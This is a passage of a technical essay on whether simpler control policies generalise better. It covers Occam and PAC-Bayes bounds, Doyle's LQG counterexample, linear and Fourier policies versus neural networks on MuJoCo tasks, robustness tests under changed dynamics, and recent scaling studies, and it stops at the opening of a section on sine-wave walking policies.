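Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. For learned policies, one version of it is a theorem about description length. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) states the theorem for learning in general, and it also applies to control when the returns lie between 0 and 1.

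Suppose an experimenter draws $n$ training environments independently from $p_{\text{train}}(\Theta)$, runs a policy once in each, and averages the returns to get $\hat\eta(\pi)$. This average estimates $\eta(\pi)$, the expected return over the whole training distribution, but it may be too high if the draw happened to contain easy environments.

For a policy fixed before the draw, a lot of luck is unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

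$$\Pr\left[\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) > \epsilon\right] \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 environments, the chance of overestimating the return by more than 0.05 is below 0.7 percent.

Training, however, chooses the policy after the environments are drawn. It compares many candidates on them and keeps one that scored well, which favours lucky candidates. With $M$ candidates, the chance that luck inflates at least one score by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $M e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$.

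Description length enters here because there are only $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, and hence at most $2^L$ policies with descriptions of that length. Setting $2^L e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all $L$-bit policies at once. It therefore holds for whichever of them training selects, and by whatever method.

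Like a percentage loss, this gap can be small simply because the policy does badly throughout. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer a short policy only if its training return is about as good as the longer one's.

### The bound for Hopper

Suppose someone trains a policy on 1,000 Hoppers with different masses and frictions, stores each weight in 8 bits, and accepts a 5 percent chance that the bound fails.

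| Policy | Weights | Bits | Bound, $n = 1000$ | Bound, $n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36 | 288 | 0.32 | 10 |
| Two layers of 64 units | 5,123 | 40,984 | 3.8 | 119 |

If returns are scaled so that 0 means no return and 1 means the task's threshold of 3,800, a gap of 0.32 is about 1,200 points. That guarantee is loose, but it rules out some outcomes. The network's bound of 3.8 is uninformative because returns between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Lowering it to 0.32 would take about 140,000 environments.

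An empty bound means only that this method of counting can't rule out that the network generalises badly, not that it does. The bound also depends on how precisely the weights are stored. With 32 bits per weight, the linear policy's bound doubles to 0.63.

Both bounds are vacuous in the last column. Standard benchmarks fall in that column when the test varies the dynamics, because training used a single set of masses and frictions. Training on that one Hopper for millions of steps samples more starting states and more noise, but no more draws of $\Theta$. The Occam bound therefore gives no reason to expect a linear policy trained this way to cope better with a heavier torso.

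### Large networks with short descriptions

Many networks can be described with fewer than eight bits per weight. The bound also holds when descriptions differ in length, provided that the code is chosen before anyone sees the training environments and that no description is the beginning of another. For example, a code could describe a linear policy with one bit that marks it as linear, followed by its 36 weights at eight bits each. The large network that computes a linear function would then need 289 bits, and its bound would again be 0.32.

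Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses bounds of this kind to argue against restricting the form of a model. He recommends a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. In one demonstration, he fitted curves with a polynomial of order 2, a polynomial of order 15, and a polynomial of order 15 with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two on all three problems and at every amount of data, because it used the higher-order terms only when they were needed to fit the data. If the same holds for policies, a large network with the right preference could do as well as a linear policy where a linear policy is enough, and better elsewhere.

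Whether trained networks have such a preference is an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the solutions many learning methods find on real data are highly compressible, which makes the bound informative even for models with more parameters than data points. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an analysis by Mingard and colleagues in which a deep network's prior probability for a function, before any training data, fell as the function's compressed length increased. Both results concern prediction, and a reinforcement learning program that collects its own data and exploits a simulator may learn less compressible functions.

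*Solomonoff induction* also raises a more basic objection: every predictor is simple in some description language, so the choice of language is itself an assumption. The invariance theorem, which defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can cite in reply, does little to answer this objection here. Under the theorem, switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, but that constant may be far larger than the 288 bits of a linear policy. The bound holds in any language fixed in advance, but it is useful only if good policies happen to be short in that language, and a proof about code lengths can't establish that for a walking robot.

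### Test conditions from another distribution

The Occam argument covers only in-distribution tests, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state at the outset. This excludes most of the changes that matter to a plant operator, such as wear that the simulator never included. To cover those changes, the argument needs the further premise that policies which do well in training and have short descriptions also tend to do well outside the training range.

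Simplicity might plausibly help because a policy with little room to store details has little room for the simulator quirks that worried Recht. But a short policy can still depend on one number that happens to be right only under nominal conditions. For example, gains of 1.2 and 0.7 take the same number of bits to write down, yet in the one-dimensional plant only the gain of 0.7 keeps the system stable when actuator strength increases by 90 percent.

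### PAC-Bayes control

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, developed a version of the argument for robots, using a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They replace the single policy with a probability distribution $P$ over policies, from which the robot draws one for each run. Before seeing any training environment, the designer chooses a prior distribution $P_0$. Training then shifts probability towards policies that do well. For costs between 0 and 1 and $N$ training environments, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

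$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $C_S$ is the average training cost and $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the expected cost in new environments from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It replaces $L \ln 2$ in the Occam bound. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over $2^L$ policies and training selects one of them, $D$ is exactly $L \ln 2$. In this theory, a complex policy is one that training moved far from the designer's first guess. The learning program minimises the whole right-hand side, so $D$ increases only if the training cost falls enough to compensate.

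Majumdar and colleagues first tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that drives at a fixed speed through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures distances along 20 rays, and the steering command is a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so nearby obstacles count for more. A run gets a penalty of 1 if the robot hits something within five seconds and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the program chose among 50 sets of weights, for which $D$ can't exceed $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. They also tested a simulated arm that picks up objects and a real 75-gram drone. Each guarantee in the table holds with 99 percent probability.

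| Task | Policies available | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 50 | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Wheeled robot | 50 | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Wheeled robot | 50 | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Wheeled robot | 10 continuous parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping arm | neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 100 | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

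With 100 training environments, the policy with ten continuous parameters performed slightly better than the one chosen from a set of 50, but its guarantee was almost five points lower. The smaller set of policies allowed a stronger guarantee but did not improve the robot's driving.

The grasping task gives some evidence that penalising complexity improves performance. The same network succeeded on about 78 percent of 1,000 new objects when trained without the penalty and 82 percent when trained with it. That difference is roughly twice the test's sampling error, but it comes from one trained policy of each kind, and only the penalised policy was stochastic.

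For the drone, the guarantee applies to simulated environments, and the flights test whether it carries over to real ones. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guarantee carrying over, but also with a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The drone also had no obstacle sensor. Instead, a computer used positions from a motion-capture system to calculate what such a sensor would have measured.

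In these experiments, the environments differed mainly in obstacles and objects, and the robot's dynamics stayed the same, though the theory allows an environment to include wind or any other external factor. Later work moved closer to changed dynamics. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) obtained guarantees for deep network policies, including one for a simulated four-legged robot on rough terrain. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) combined the PAC-Bayes bound over environments with a worst-case guarantee over a stated set of disturbances.

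Majumdar and colleagues also extended their bound to test distributions whose divergence from the training distribution is at most a known number $B$. In their example, the test obstacles were on average 0.11 metres larger, which gave $B = 0.0819$. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent and the measured rate was 91.8 percent. For a policy trained and tested on the original obstacles, the guaranteed rate was 93 percent.

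The guarantee weakens quickly as $B$ grows. Suppose the robot from the earlier example, trained on payloads of 1 to 3 kilograms, now carries only payloads spread evenly between 2.5 and 3. The divergence is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the robot is known to fail in 5 percent of training environments, the extended bound allows it to fail in up to 67 percent of the new ones. A payload of 5 kilograms makes the divergence infinite, because it had zero probability in training, and the bound then allows any failure rate. The same applies to every changed mass or friction when training used only the default Hopper.

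### Doyle's counterexample

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem in control theory is a direct test of whether a simple form ensures robustness. The plant is linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the controller must minimise a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If the controller can measure the whole state without noise, the optimal policy is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables, and in continuous time it has generous stability margins. The loop stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. If the measurements are noisy or incomplete, the optimal controller is still linear, but it first estimates the state by combining the measurements with a model of the plant, and then applies the same weighted sum to the estimate.

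Engineers in the 1970s wanted to know which stability margins were still guaranteed after an estimator was added to a controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that LQG regulators, which include an estimator, have no guaranteed margins.

His proof is an example with two state variables, one input and one measurement:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

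The dots denote rates of change, $w$ is a disturbance, $v$ is measurement noise, and $m$ is the strength of the actuator, which the designer takes to be 1. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbance. The optimal controller then depends on two numbers, $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ for the feedback and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$ for the estimator. Doyle's stability conditions require

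$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} < m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

For $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than expected therefore makes the optimal loop unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ can make this range arbitrarily narrow, and no choice of them keeps the loop stable if the actuator is more than 6.25 percent stronger than expected. The loop is this sensitive because the estimator predicts the effect of each action from the nominal strength, so with any other strength the controller acts on wrong estimates. Doyle adds that similar examples can be constructed with plants that are stable on their own, and that designers therefore have to check the margins of every design.

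Learned controllers can have the same problem. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used policy search to tune a linear controller with four parameters and two state variables for a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant. The search took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. The best policy had a cost about 8 percent above the optimum. It kept the plant stable only while the loop gain stayed between 0.963 and 1.011 times its nominal value, and its phase margin was a third of a degree.

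Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected return exactly, as if they had unlimited training data, so the gap that the Occam bound limits was zero. The policy handled new noise from the training distribution exactly as well as in training, but an actuator 2 percent stronger would have made the plant unstable. They widened the stability margins by adding random disturbances to the plant's input during training, which somewhat reduced nominal performance.

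## Few parameters against many

Venkataraman and Seiler's four-parameter controller was fragile, but Doyle had chosen its plant to make a point, and controllers for walking robots may be less fragile. Three studies published between 2017 and 2019 compared small policies with larger ones on simulated robots. Two mainly tested whether small policies could learn the standard tasks at all. Only the third changed the dynamics after training, and it compared two sizes of neural network but no purely linear policy.

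### Linear policies on the standard tasks

By 2017, researchers routinely trained multi-layer neural networks for the MuJoCo tasks and seldom checked whether something simpler would do. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried two simpler policies. The linear one draws each action from a normal distribution centred on a weighted sum of the observations:

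$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(W o_t + c,\ \sigma).$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the constants $c$ and the spread $\sigma$. The spread makes the robot try actions slightly different from its current best guess.

The other policy first converts the observation into a list of features,

$$y_i = \sin\left(\frac{\sum_j P_{ij}\, o_j}{\ell} + \phi_i\right),$$

and then takes a weighted sum of these features instead of the raw observations. The program draws the numbers $P_{ij}$ and $\phi_i$ at random before training and never changes them. The constant $\ell$ is roughly the typical distance between two observations, and a smaller value would make the features vary faster. These are known as random Fourier features. The result is equivalent to a neural network with a frozen first layer, so it can represent curved functions although training adjusts only the last layer.

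For Walker2d, which has 17 observations and 6 torques, the linear policy has 108 weights and constants, a policy with 500 Fourier features has 3,006, and a network with two layers of 64 units has 5,702. The Fourier policy also contains 9,000 frozen random numbers, but these add almost nothing to its description length, because the seed of the random number generator can reproduce them.

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained both policies with a natural policy gradient, which repeats four steps:

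1. Run the current policy several times and record the observations, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each action, meaning how much more reward followed it than one would expect from that state. The expectation comes from a separate value function, fitted to the previous round of runs.
3. Compute the gradient $g$, the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely:

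$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

4. Correct this direction with the Fisher matrix $F$, which measures how strongly each change of parameters alters the probabilities of the actions, and take a step of fixed size $\delta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

For the linear policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weight from observation $j$ to torque $i$ is $(a_i - \bar a_i)\,o_j/\sigma_i^2$, where $\bar a_i$ is the average torque the policy would command. If a larger torque than usual worked well while $o_j$ was positive, the weight goes up. The Fisher matrix makes the step independent of units, such as whether a joint speed is in degrees or radians per second. The same step size, $\delta = 0.05$, worked for every task.

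The table gives the final scores. Each simple policy has one score for actions drawn at random from its distribution, as in training, and another for always taking the average action. The network scores come from training with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a closely related method. Swimmer is a chain of links that propels itself through a fluid.

| Task | Linear, random actions | Linear, average action | Fourier, random actions | Fourier, average action | Network |
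|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 366 | 361 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,651 | 3,590 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 4,149 | 6,477 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,234 | 5,631 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,607 | 4,297 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,440 | 6,237 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that the Fourier policy can beat the network on five of the six tasks. It does so with average actions but wins on only three tasks with random actions. The linear policy beats the network only on Swimmer. With average actions, it scores within 1 percent of the network on Hopper and Humanoid, and 14 percent below it on HalfCheetah.

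Small differences in this table mean little. The simple policies' scores are averages over three random seeds, while the network scores come from the OpenAI Gym website as of 24 February 2017. Rajeswaran and colleagues say they could match those scores with their own networks but used published figures for a more objective comparison. Different people therefore tuned the simple policies and the networks, so the large gaps, such as the one on Swimmer, may come as much from the training as from the type of policy.

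They also report that linear policies train almost 20 times faster. Most of the speedup must come from faster computation, because the linear policy often needed more runs. To reach a score of 4,390 on Walker2d, it took 36,840 runs and the network took 14,250. On Ant, the linear policy needed fewer runs, 39,240 against the network's 73,500. Each target score was 90 percent of the linear policy's final score, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly a network reaches scores that a linear policy can't.

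### Getting up after a fall

A policy could score highly on these tasks and still fail when disturbed. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual gait, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after they changed its heading. The standard tasks start every run from nearly the same pose and usually end it after a fall, so a policy never practises in other states.

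This may also explain why linear policies did so well. Over a small enough region, any smooth function is close to a linear one, and a robot that repeats the same stride visits only a small region. In the NIPS reviews of *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), one reviewer made a similar point, calling it possibly "unsurprising" that a linear policy does well in a narrow state space, and asked for learning curves comparing the network, linear and Fourier policies on harder tasks.

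Rajeswaran and colleagues did design harder versions of Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Some walker runs began with the robot lying on the ground, and no run stopped after a fall. The reward for Hopper and Walker2d became

$$r = v_x - 3\,(p_z - p_z^{\text{des}})^2 - 0.1\,\|a\|^2,$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed, $p_z$ the height of the torso and $p_z^{\text{des}}$ the desired height. The robot therefore had to learn to get up as well as walk. They also made some robots heavier or weaker, so that policies could not solve the task by brute force. The robots were the same in training and in testing, however, so this was not a test under changed dynamics.

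The ranking on the harder walker task differed from that on the easy tasks. The policy with 500 Fourier features scored highest, followed by the neural network and then the linear policy. Policies with fewer Fourier features did worse than the one with 500. The linear policy still got up and moved forward, but with a less efficient gait. The curves are again averages over three seeds, and the paper shows them only for the walker. They suggest that a policy needs more parameters when it has to handle a wider range of states. Once it has enough, a more elaborate architecture has no obvious benefit, since the 500-feature policy outscored the neural network despite having only one trained layer.

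In a separate test, Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed the hopper and the walker for half a second along their direction of movement, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees either way, and measured how far each then travelled. None of the robots had experienced such disturbances in training. They report that the Fourier policy was more robust, but their graphs compare three ways of training: runs that stop after a fall, runs that start in the usual pose and continue after a fall, and runs with varied starting poses. Varied starting poses gave the best results. The test is good evidence that practice in more states helps a robot recover from a push. However, it does not compare a linear policy with a network, and a push briefly changes the robot's state but not its mass, friction or motors.

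Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote that the benchmark tasks of the time could not settle which architecture is best. They recommended against defaulting to a complex policy without a side-by-side comparison.

### Random search over linear policies

Natural policy gradients are a fairly elaborate way to train a simple policy. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method, augmented random search, repeatedly changes the policy's weights at random and moves them in the directions that raise the return. It uses no gradient formula, value function or random actions.

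The policy is a matrix $M$ that multiplies the observations, after the program has subtracted each observation's mean and divided by its standard deviation. For Hopper, $M$ has 33 entries. In its fullest version, the search works as follows:

1. Set every entry of $M$ to zero.
2. Draw $N$ random matrices $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_N$ of the same shape as $M$.
3. For each $\Delta_k$, run the robot once with weights $M + \nu\Delta_k$ and once with $M - \nu\Delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Call the two returns $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
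4. Keep the $m$ directions in which the better of the two returns was highest, and discard the rest.
5. Move the weights towards the better side of each remaining direction:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{m\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\Delta_k,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2m$ returns.

6. Update the mean and standard deviation of every observation, and return to step 2.

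On the one-dimensional plant from the earlier examples, $M$ is the gain $k$. Suppose the search has reached $k = 0.7$ and tries 0.8 and 0.6. The costs at nominal conditions are 1.19 and 1.56, so the search raises the gain, and it continues until the gain is close to 1.2, which is ideal for the nominal plant but less tolerant of a stronger actuator. Using a simple policy and a simple search does not prevent this, because neither contains any information about other plants.

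The additions to the basic search greatly reduce the number of runs it needs. Without normalised observations, the same change in a weight has a much larger effect for an observation near 100 than for one near 1. With only the division by $\sigma_R$ added, the search needed about 89,000 runs to reach a return of 3,120 on Hopper, and it never learned to control the Humanoid. Normalising the observations reduced the number for Hopper to about 3,000, and discarding the poorer directions reduced it to about 2,000. For Walker2d, the numbers were 392,000, 89,600 and 24,000.

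Steps are divided by $\sigma_R$ because returns vary more as a policy improves. Without the division, steps after 300 rounds would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. Mania and colleagues observed that once a Humanoid policy scores well, a small change to its weights can make the robot fall early, which suggests that high-scoring linear policies may be fragile. Changing the weights generally differs from changing the plant, but for a linear policy, multiplying all the weights and constants by 1.1 has the same effect as fitting motors that are 10 percent stronger. However, Mania and colleagues perturbed weights in random directions and did not test stronger motors.

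The conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, reports best scores for linear policies of 3,909 on Hopper, 6,722 on HalfCheetah, 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid. Mania and colleagues had seen no higher scores on Walker2d or Humanoid from any kind of policy. Each figure is the maximum over three seeds and all the settings they tried, so it shows what a linear policy can achieve rather than what a user should expect from one attempt.

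Neural networks did better in some of the comparisons. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, random search scored about 5,000 and the network-based algorithm SAC about 11,500. After one million steps on Walker2d, random search scored 894 and PPO about 3,500. Mania and colleagues read the network scores off graphs in other papers, but the gaps are too large to be due to reading errors.

Random search needed far less computation than evolution strategies, a similar search that trains a neural network. It reached a return of 6,000 on Humanoid in a median of 21 minutes on a 48-processor machine, or about 16 hours of processor time, whereas evolution strategies had needed 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 hours. A linear policy can still have many parameters. In the version of Humanoid with 348 observations and 17 torques, it has 5,916 weights, more than a Hopper network with two layers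 of 64 units.

Because training took so little computation, Mania and colleagues could repeat it with 100 random seeds for each task. About 70 percent of the seeds produced a successful policy on every task except Walker2d, where only 20 percent did. A researcher using three seeds, the usual number at the time, would have had a 51 percent chance of seeing no success on Walker2d. Some Humanoid policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Policies with the same number of parameters, whether 33 or 5,916, can therefore behave very differently, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally robust.

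Mania and colleagues also found a flaw in how the tasks award points. Humanoid pays 5 points for every step without a fall, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Random search kept finding policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues had to remove this bonus during training. The bonus also makes the earlier Humanoid results look closer than they are. With random actions, the linear policy of Rajeswaran and colleagues scored 5,873 and the network 6,482, a gap of 9 percent. Subtracting the 5,000 points for standing leaves 873 and 1,482, a gap of 41 percent.

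### What success on easy tasks proves

If a linear policy can match a neural network, either the network is unnecessarily complicated or the task is too easy to tell them apart. Recht (2018) favoured the second explanation in a blog post about the random-search results, concluding that "these MuJoCo demos are easy". To run fast, MuJoCo smooths the contact between foot and ground. On a real robot the forces change abruptly at contact, which is much of what makes walking difficult. Recht showed four Humanoid gaits that each scored over 6,000 points but looked unrealistic, and he doubted that even the record-scoring gait would work on a real robot.

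His objection weakens the case for simple policies in two ways. A linear policy that matches a network on an easy task may still do worse on a hard one, such as control from camera images. And a policy that scores well by exploiting smoothed contacts may fail on a real floor, whether it has 33 parameters or 33,000. The objection applies equally to claims that networks are better because they score higher on the same tasks.

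Mania and colleagues recommended that researchers tune a method on one set of problems and evaluate it on another, but did not do this themselves. They evaluated each linear policy on 100 new runs of the task it had trained on, with the same body and floor. So neither they nor Rajeswaran and colleagues measured whether linear policies lose less performance than networks when a mass or friction coefficient changes.

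### Sixteen units against sixty-four

Zhao and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They trained PPO policies with two layers of 64 units and others with two layers of 16, then tested both under conditions absent from training. The five tasks were Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, balancing one pole on a cart, and balancing two poles joined end to end on a cart. For Hopper, the smaller network has 515 parameters, about a tenth as many as the larger one. For each combination of task and method, they trained 12 policies with different seeds and ran each policy 20 times under each test condition.

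Zhao and colleagues ran four kinds of test. Three added noise at every step, to the observations, the actions or the physical parameters. The fourth changed the physical parameters only between runs. They repeated each test with larger and larger variations and summarised the returns by the area under the curve. The table shows these areas for the fourth test, including the area for a 64-unit network trained with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its actions random. The last column gives the correlation between training return and test score across seven variants of PPO.

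| Task | 64 units | 16 units | 64 units with entropy bonus | Correlation of training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 ± 567 | 2,316 ± 618 | 3,272 ± 740 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | 1,640 ± 507 | 1,970 ± 543 | 1,780 ± 259 | −0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 ± 584 | 3,035 ± 1,310 | 2,677 ± 1,454 | −0.48 |
| Single pole | 942 ± 178 | 999 ± 4 | 1,000 ± 0.3 | −0.63 |
| Double pole | 7,014 ± 851 | 8,032 ± 189 | 7,437 ± 697 | +0.32 |

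The smaller network had the higher mean on all five tasks, both without added noise and in each of the three noise tests, for a total of 20 comparisons. With noise in Hopper's observations, for example, it scored 937 and the larger network scored 593. Zhao and colleagues also tried both sizes in a policy that adds a linear part to the network, and the smaller version had the higher mean in 17 of 20 comparisons.

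The 20 wins out of 20 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four tests on each task used the same 12 policies of each size. There are only five independent comparisons, and if size made no difference, the smaller network would win all five about 3 percent of the time. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the 12 policies, the gap under changed parameters is more than twice its standard error only on HalfCheetah and the double pole. On Walker2d it is smaller than its standard error.

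A higher area under the curve can also come from better performance at every setting, including the nominal one. The table of areas doesn't list nominal returns for the two sizes, so we can't calculate how much performance each lost when the dynamics changed. Zhao and colleagues list only one set of PPO settings, with one learning rate. If they used it for both networks, part of the gap may be due to those settings suiting one size better. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that smaller policies do better under changed dynamics, and the smaller network scored higher on every task.

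On Walker2d, adding the entropy bonus raised the larger network's score to 3,272, while shrinking the network raised it only to 2,316. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smaller network did better than the larger one with the bonus. These results partly support Wilson's advice to keep a flexible model and add a soft preference for simple solutions, although a bonus for random actions is not exactly the same as a preference for simplicity. Zhao and colleagues note that no remedy was best on every task.

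The last column shows only some of the correlations between training return and test score. Across all five tasks and four tests, 18 of the 20 correlations were negative. The 20 values ranged from −0.95 for HalfCheetah with noisy observations to +0.32 for the double pole with changed parameters. The value for Walker2d with noisy observations was −0.76. Zhao and colleagues infer that researchers who choose the algorithm with the best training return will often choose the least robust one.

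Each correlation rests on only seven points, so it has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only three of the 20 are. Some of the negative values may also have a more ordinary explanation than overfitting. A policy that receives a bonus for random actions will probably collect less reward during training, since some of those actions are poor, and the same may be true of a policy that trains against disturbed observations. Such a method would have a low training return and a high test score even if the other methods had not overfitted.

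A curve for a single method avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues followed PPO through its training on Walker2d. The training return and the test score rose together at first, but with further training the policy began to overfit and the test score no longer kept pace. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the length of training also affects how closely a policy fits its simulator.

Training on varied dynamics did not clearly help on Walker2d. Under moderate parameter changes, policies trained this way scored 2,985 and ordinary ones 3,229. Under larger changes, the scores were almost equal, at 2,468 and 2,462. On HalfCheetah, however, varied training doubled the area under the curve from 1,871 to 3,748, which was also higher than the smaller network's result. On some systems, varying the simulator may therefore help more than choosing a smaller network.

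### Larger networks since 2024

All the networks in these three studies are small by current standards. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups found ways to train much larger ones for continuous control, and their results contradict the idea that small networks are generally better under training conditions.

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) combined larger networks with normalisation inside the network and other measures that keep training stable. The resulting method, BRO, scored higher as the networks grew. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the function that estimates future reward during training. A plant operator runs only the policy, so this result is compatible with using a small policy. The comparisons measured performance on the training tasks, not under changed dynamics.

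*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also reports higher scores from larger networks on the tasks used for training. Its architecture normalises the observations and adds a direct path around each layer, so that the network starts close to a simple function and becomes more complex only where training requires it. The paper calls this a simplicity bias. By that measure, a network with millions of parameters can be simpler than a small one. The Occam bound depends on the same distinction between parameter count and description length.

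*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes a randomly chosen share of a network's connections before training. Large networks thinned this way earned higher returns than large networks with all their connections. Here too, the returns were measured on the training tasks.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to move simulated robots to commanded goals. The deeper networks reached the goals far more often than the usual shallow ones. Deeper networks also did better in a maze when trained with goals close to the start and tested with goals farther away. The robot and the maze stayed the same, so this tested generalisation to new goals but not to changed dynamics.

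Policies can also be too small. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes policies that learn to imitate an expert. Shrinking the policy network from two layers of 1,024 units lowered the score substantially, while the network that learned the reward could be much smaller with little loss in performance. The comparison reports only the reward per run and includes no change of dynamics.

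The higher scores of large networks matter even when conditions change, because a policy that starts with a higher return can lose a larger share of it and still outperform a smaller network. The four scaling studies did not measure how much return large modern networks lose under changed conditions, so they do not show whether this happens.

An experiment to isolate the effect of size would train linear, small and large policies with the same algorithm, tune each one separately, and then freeze them and vary mass, friction and delay. It would report scores under nominal and shifted conditions for many seeds. A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varied policy size and tested the frozen policies under changed dynamics, but the search was too brief to rule one out. The robustness suites don't provide this comparison either. Chen and colleagues' *RobustRLlib*, for example,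 groups methods by how they learn, which shift they target and which standard algorithm they build on, but not by network size.

*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent work. It varied the width of two-layer networks on two pole-balancing tasks, with ten seeds for each width. On CartPole, where the controller can only push the cart left or right and a perfect run scores about 99, the DQN algorithm improved from 42 to 75 as the layers grew from 8 to 256 units, and PPO improved from 90 to 99. On the version with continuous forces, PPO fell from 86 with 32 units to 59 with 512, while TD3 scored 100 at every width. The effect of size therefore depends on the training algorithm, even on tasks this simple.

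In a second experiment, Eshwar and colleagues halved or doubled gravity, the mass of the cart or the mass of the pole. All the algorithms remained fairly stable across these changes. However, each algorithm trained from scratch on every altered plant, with settings tuned on the original. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithms can learn to balance a heavier pole, but it does not test whether a policy trained on one pole can balance a heavier one.

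## Policies with built-in structure: oscillators, formulas and rules

A neural network of any width starts training with no knowledge of the task. A designer can build such knowledge into the form of the policy. Walking is periodic, so a walking policy can consist of sine waves. Doubling the number of servers behind a website roughly halves the load on each, so a rule for adding servers can be a simple proportion. These policies also have few parameters, so it is hard to tell whether they benefit from having fewer parameters or from having the right form.

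### Walking with sine waves

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the observations altogether. In their policy, each joint follows a sine wave:

$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = A_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + c_i.$$

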